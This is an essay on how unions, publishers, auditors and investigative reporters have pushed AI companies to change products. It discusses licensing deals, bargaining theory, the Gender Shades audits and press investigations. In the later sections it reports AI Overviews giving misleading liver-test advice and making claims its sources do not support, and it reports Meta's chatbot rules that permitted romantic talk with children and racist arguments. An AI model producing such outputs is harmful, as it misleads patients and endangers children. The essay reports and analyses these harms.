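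The unions have the better argument about notice and review. Sixty days is a short delay for a tool that a publisher expects to use for years, and at Politico a review might have caught the claim about *Roe v. Wade* before subscribers read it. Publishers have a better case against a complete ban on AI-related job losses. A newspaper that has lost more than a third of its online visitors may not be able to keep every job, and a rule that protects copy editors could lead it to cut reporters instead.

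Publishers are also right that fixed wording goes out of date quickly, but this can hurt unions as much as employers. Politico's clause on newsgathering predates Report Builder. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents journalists at the Associated Press, compared bargaining over AI to "nailing Jell-O to the wall". Regular talks during a contract would help both sides, provided the union could take serious disagreements to arbitration.

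Unions elsewhere often have fewer rules on AI that they can enforce. Italy's main journalists' union called two days of strikes because publishers would not accept basic rules on AI. In the Philippines, a director of the national journalists' union said the union could do little more than issue statements and recommendations, because the few unions at individual companies hold the bargaining power.

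### Staff objections to licensing deals

Unions have also raised concerns about publishers' licensing deals, which send journalists' work to AI developers even if the newsroom never uses AI. When Vox Media and *The Atlantic* announced deals with OpenAI in May 2024, unions at both publishers objected that management had left staff out of the decision and told them too little about the terms, but the deals went ahead.

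Staff have little legal power to stop such a deal because the employer usually owns the copyright. Vetter made the same point about McClatchy's rewriting tool, saying of reporters' work, "It belongs to us." Politico's contract requires the company to notify and credit employees when it reuses their work in a different format, such as a book. A union could try to argue that this covers licensing to a chatbot, but the clause gives journalists no share of the fee.

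Unions now also face the question of whether an employer that sells journalists' work to an AI developer should pay the people who produced it, according to the Reuters Institute. Winton said that people take a job to write for a publication, not to become "part of this blob of AI that goes on forever". Publishers can answer that salaries already pay for the articles and that licensing income helps fund the newsroom. That answer would be more convincing if publishers told staff how much they received and how they spent it.

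Money would not resolve every objection. Lange, who has written about domestic violence and sexual assault, worried that she could not promise a victim that their story would stay out of "a glorified chatbot". She meant McClatchy's own tool, but a licensing deal creates the same problem on a larger scale. Ananny and Karr, in research on media unions quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, found that workers want to be able to opt out of AI training. A publisher could exclude sensitive articles from a deal without giving every reporter a veto, but the union would first need to know what the deal covered.

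### The employer and the developer

The *Bee*'s journalists changed how McClatchy credited stories written with Claude, but they had no contract with Anthropic and did not change Claude itself. Politico stopped offering Report Builder, but the agreement does not prevent Capitol AI from selling similar software to another publisher. Britain's National Union of Journalists had even less leverage when it called on Apple to remove its news summaries, because Apple did not employ the union's members.

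Unions could influence developers indirectly. If enough publishers had to label and review AI-written text, suppliers would have a reason to build labels and approval steps into their products. But since an update in April 2026, McClatchy's tool no longer automatically adds an AI disclaimer to the explainers it writes for Google, so staff have to add one themselves.

One of McClatchy's suppliers, the AI company Nota, did make a change that spring, but apparently because of reporting rather than bargaining. Poynter revealed that Nota had copied material from its own clients, including McClatchy's *Kansas City Star*, for a network of local news websites. Nota then closed the network. The only evidence that Poynter's report caused the closure is the timing, but it is persuasive, since a supplier caught taking its customers' articles risks losing their business.

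Microsoft develops AI and also employs union members. It has an agreement with the Communications Workers of America on AI in the workplace, and some of its union contracts require notice when AI affects members' work. These terms cover the jobs of Microsoft's own employees and don't give those employees or journalists a say in how Copilot summarizes the news.

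## The press compared with other private checks on AI companies

Unlike a union, which can hold a publisher to a contract, most critics of an AI product have no contract with the company that makes it. Older research by economists and lawyers on how outsiders put pressure on companies explains some of what publishers have and haven't achieved. Academic auditors and investigative reporters have also got AI companies to change products, sometimes within weeks and without owning anything the companies needed.

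### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. If customers leave, the company loses money but has to guess why. If they complain, it learns the reason but can ignore them when they have nowhere else to go. Complaints therefore tend to work best when people could leave but haven't yet.

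Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railway no longer heard from them, and public money covered its losses.

A publisher supplies articles to an AI developer and can leave by withholding them. On Hirschman's account, developers should pay most attention to publishers whose articles they need and who could credibly withdraw them. This fits the licensing market, where the largest groups get the largest contracts. It also fits Google's case. While publishers couldn't leave AI Overviews without risking their place in search, Google had little reason to give them an opt-out. There is also a rough parallel to Hirschman's railway example, because a large publisher that signs with a developer has less reason to complain about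 it, and small newspapers lose a powerful ally.

Apple's suspension of its news summaries fits less well, because the BBC had no practical way to leave. Apple had more to fear from the people who read about the errors, many of whom owned iPhones.

### Winning over the public

In *Private Politics*, the political economist David Baron (2003) applied that term to conflicts that people try to settle "without reliance on the law or government". In his account, an activist and a company compete for public support and then bargain over what the company will change.

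Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, describes which companies are vulnerable to activists. The easiest targets sell to consumers who can easily switch to a competitor, and their activities visibly harm other people. The activist also needs an issue that is simple, morally compelling and likely to attract the media.

Baron's main example is Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell, which planned to sink an oil storage platform called the Brent Spar in the North Sea. Activists occupied the platform and brought nine journalists. German drivers boycotted Shell, its sales there fell by 20% to 30%, and Shell UK gave up the plan. An article in the journal *Nature* then concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done minimal environmental harm. Greenpeace had estimated that the platform held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, while Shell had estimated 100. Greenpeace later apologized for its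 figure. A company may give in to a campaign whose facts are wrong, so a product change is poor evidence that the critics were right.

Apple was an ideal target by Baron's criteria, because it sells to consumers and anyone can understand a false headline with the BBC's logo beside it. The public broadcasters had a harder case to make, because their evidence was a rate of significant issues across thousands of answers, which needs explaining. Common Crawl and the firms that resell scraped pages should be even harder to embarrass, since they have few customers among the general public.

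Companies can also fight back. In 1982, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott unless it did more business with black-owned companies. The brewer publicized its existing minority programs, and Jackson never got the agreement he wanted. Google similarly answered studies of lost traffic by saying that clicks were stable, though it gave no figures.

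Baron thinks that most boycotts probably fail and that people remember the few that worked. The same is likely true of the press's complaints to AI developers, since no one keeps track of the ones that go unanswered. But some companies change their policies early to avoid becoming targets, and those changes are never counted as successes. It is therefore hard to say whether the known cases overstate or understate the effect of this pressure.

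### Bargaining with a court in the background

Baron's definition leaves out disputes in which one side can go to court. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, asked how the law affects couples who settle the terms of their divorce themselves. They argued that what a court would order gives each spouse "bargaining chips". A mother who would win custody at trial won't accept less in a private settlement unless she gets something in return. The outcome also depends on what each spouse wants, how uncertain the court's ruling is, how each feels about that risk, who can better bear the costs, and how well each bluffs.

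Suppose the Eastmere Courier has a copyright claim against an AI developer, worth $100,000 if it wins, and a trial would cost each side $30,000. Both sides put the Courier's chances at 40%. The Courier then expects to gain $10,000 from a trial, which is 40% of $100,000 minus its costs, and the developer expects to lose $70,000. Any settlement between those sums is better for both than a trial, assuming neither cares about the risk itself.

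Now suppose the Courier puts its chances at 80% and the developer puts them at 10%. The Courier won't accept less than $50,000, and the developer won't pay more than $40,000, so they go to trial. But if the Courier can't afford the $30,000 for a trial, its threat to sue isn't credible, and the developer may offer it nothing.

On this account, the price of a license depends partly on what people expect courts to decide. Judge Stein's ruling on fair use could therefore change the terms publishers negotiate, even if they never sued. A publisher with money for lawyers should also get better terms than a poorer one with an equally good claim.

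Divorcing spouses seldom care about setting a precedent, but Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that "repeat players" such as insurance companies do. OpenAI and the *New York Times* are both repeat players. If OpenAI pays the *Times* a large sum, hundreds of other newspapers will know what to ask for, while a ruling for the *Times* would strengthen its bargaining position with every other developer. This may be partly why their case has gone on for so long. Such reasons are easy to find after the fact, though, and Mnookin and Kornhauser conceded that no one could confidently predict outcomes from any existing theory of bargaining.

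### The Gender Shades audits

The broadcasters' tests of AI assistants were a kind of outside audit, and an earlier audit had much clearer results. In 2017, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Their study, Gender Shades, covered products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The photographs showed members of parliaments, about half of them lighter-skinned and half darker-skinned. The products made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

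Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results without company names in December 2017, then published them with the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

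| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon (added in 2018) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (added in 2018) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

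All three of the original companies released new versions within seven months. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced theirs, which is strong evidence that the audit caused those changes. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own audit, but the test has definite right answers, which leaves less room for bias than a journalist's judgment of whether a summary lacks context.

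The retest also showed that one of IBM's figures was misleading. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The rates differed because IBM had counted only the answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence.

The audit had several advantages over the broadcasters' studies. Its task was narrow, the companies had time to act on a private warning, and the researchers could repeat the test cheaply. Each company also had to worry that its competitors would fix the problem first. The BBC named competitors too, but developers had no fix for wrong answers about the news similar to adding more varied photographs to a training set.

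The companies also lost no customers by fixing the errors. The audit didn't stop them from selling facial recognition to the police, and many civil rights groups considered those sales a more serious problem than the errors. In June 2020, during the protests over racism in the United States, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would pause sales to police. These decisions came more than two years after Gender Shades, so the protests probably mattered more than the audit.

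Researchers have since turned to AI summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined when the summaries appear, how good their sources are, whether their claims match those sources, and how they affect publishers. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reported on an analysis in which one in nine claims had no support in the cited source. Such a claim may still be true, but a reader who follows the link can't confirm it. Google does not seem to have announced a change in response. Nobody seems to have repeated the Gender Shades design with AI assistants by publicly testing some companies and then checking whether they improved more than others.

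### What investigative reporters changed

The *Guardian* got a quicker response from Google with a few examples. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the newspaper's first report to January 2. The *Guardian* had found wrong or misleading health advice in AI Overviews. One gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a person with serious liver disease could have compared their results with those ranges and decided they were healthy.

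Google had removed some of the summaries by January 12, according to Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026). Gizmodo checked two questions about the normal range for liver tests and found that neither still produced an AI Overview (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). But Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that Google had removed the summaries only for specific phrases, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly different wording could still bring one up.

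Google said that it acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, but it wouldn't comment on individual removals. The evidence that the *Guardian* caused the change therefore counts as "timing alone" under the test used for the other cases. Still, there is little doubt that it did, because Google removed summaries for the very searches the newspaper had shown it. The change was very small, since it helped only people who typed those exact questions and didn't change the system that wrote the answers.

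The *Guardian* also asked for a broader change, a prominent warning on every health answer. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* (Gregory) found that when users first saw the advice, nothing warned them it might be wrong, although Google had said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Google does not seem to have made any change in response. Such a warning would make the whole feature look less reliable, so it would hurt Google more than deleting two summaries.

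Reuters had a different kind of evidence against Meta, an internal document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It published parts of the document in August 2025. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It said it had not revised some other passages that Reuters had raised.

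There is strong evidence that Reuters caused the removal, since Meta said Reuters's questions prompted it. But users can't see an internal rulebook, and Meta declined to publish the new version, so the removal by itself isn't a product change by the definition used here. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. By then a US senator had opened an investigation and 44 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety, so we can't tell how much of the later change was due to Reuters alone.

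The document mattered because it was written policy. When a reporter finds one bad answer, the company can call it a rare mistake, as OpenAI did with regurgitation. Meta couldn't say that about a rule its own staff had approved. Few reporters get such a document, though, and a company that has had a leak may put less in writing.

Neither newsroom needed to own copyright or withhold articles. But in both cases the company corrected what the reporters had quoted and left related problems in place. Reporters therefore have to keep testing a product after the first correction, and that work is expensive and rarely leads to a front-page story.

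### Covering a customer or an opponent

Many of the newspapers that investigate AI companies also do business with them. The *Guardian* licenses its work to OpenAI, a competitor of Google. The CMA proposed new rules for Google's AI Overviews in the same month as the *Guardian*'s health investigation, and the newspaper's owner asked for stricter ones, so the newspaper had a commercial interest in making AI Overviews look bad. That isn't evidence that its reporting was unfair, and Google removed the summaries, which suggests that the examples were sound. But readers of the health story had good reason to want to know about the owner's dispute over AI Overviews.

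Reuters had the opposite conflict. Meta had been paying to use Reuters's news in its chatbot since October 2024, so the agency exposed one of its customers. Grants don't seem to guarantee friendly treatment either. In October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft paid for AI fellowships at five American news organizations through the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit. Two of the five, the *Seattle Times* and *Newsday*, have since sued OpenAI.

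These examples show that money from an AI company doesn't always buy silence, but not how often it does. A suppressed story leaves no trace, and an editor may just assign the reporter to something else. Suing a developer could also distort coverage by making editors more eager for stories that would help in court.

No published study seems to have measured whether licensing deals, grants or lawsuits change how news organizations cover AI companies. The nearest evidence concerns advertising. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from their advertisers. They found no such pattern in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Licensing deals could have a similar effect, and the findings suggest that a small publication with few sources of income would be more at risk than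 a national newspaper.

Researchers could study this much as Zhao and Berman studied blocking, by comparing newspapers that have signed deals to those that haven't. But newspapers that sign may already be friendlier to AI, and some deals are secret, so researchers would need articles from a long period and accurate dates for the deals.

Many news organizations disclose in their AI stories when they are suing the company concerned or licensing content to it. This helps readers judge the story, but they can't learn from it about stories the newspaper decided not to run.

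### Who is left out

Publishers speak for journalism in these disputes, but their interests can differ from those of the freelance writers they publish. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled for freelancers who objected that publishers had put their articles into electronic databases without asking. The *Times* was then in a position something like OpenAI's now. Many publishers responded to the ruling by demanding broader rights in their freelance contracts, which makes it easier for them to license the work to AI developers without sharing the fee. Freelancers are also usually outside union contracts, so they lack the protections that Politico's staff used.

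Small outlets share the large publishers' complaints but lack their bargaining power. A small paper that can't afford a lawsuit depends on a publisher like the *Times* to win a precedent. The *Times* may instead accept a private settlement that leaves the small paper with nothing, as *Folha*'s settlement did to other Brazilian newspapers.

Readers want accurate answers, and many want them free. They benefit when a broadcaster forces a company to correct false headlines, but they may lose out when a newspaper withholds its reporting and an assistant answers from a worse source. Publishers want readers to visit their sites, while a reader who only wants to know whether a footbridge is open may be happy with one sentence.

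The interests of the press can conflict even more directly with those of people who use chatbots. For example, publishers suing OpenAI wanted conversations that users had deleted. Those users were not parties to the case, and OpenAI had its own reasons for defending their privacy.

Users also have few ways to report harm. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and no independent researcher can measure the damage. The OECD's entry on the *Guardian* investigation illustrates this problem. It classifies the harm as having already happened, but an AI system wrote that classification, and the dangers it cites come from experts' warnings about what could happen to patients.

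Many of the risks from AI also have nothing to do with journalism. A publisher earns nothing by opposing software that unfairly rejects job applicants, helps someone break into a computer network, or encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. It can't prevent these harms by withholding its articles, and it usually has no right to sue over them. News organizations do investigate such things, as Reuters did with Meta, but because their reporters think the public should know, and they have to pay for the work from other income.

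Readers have some stake in publishers' commercial disputes, because a newspaper that loses its search traffic may have to cut the reporters who would have tested a chatbot's medical advice. But a licensing deal doesn't oblige a publisher to spend the money on reporting, and the largest deals go to companies that already have the largest newsrooms.
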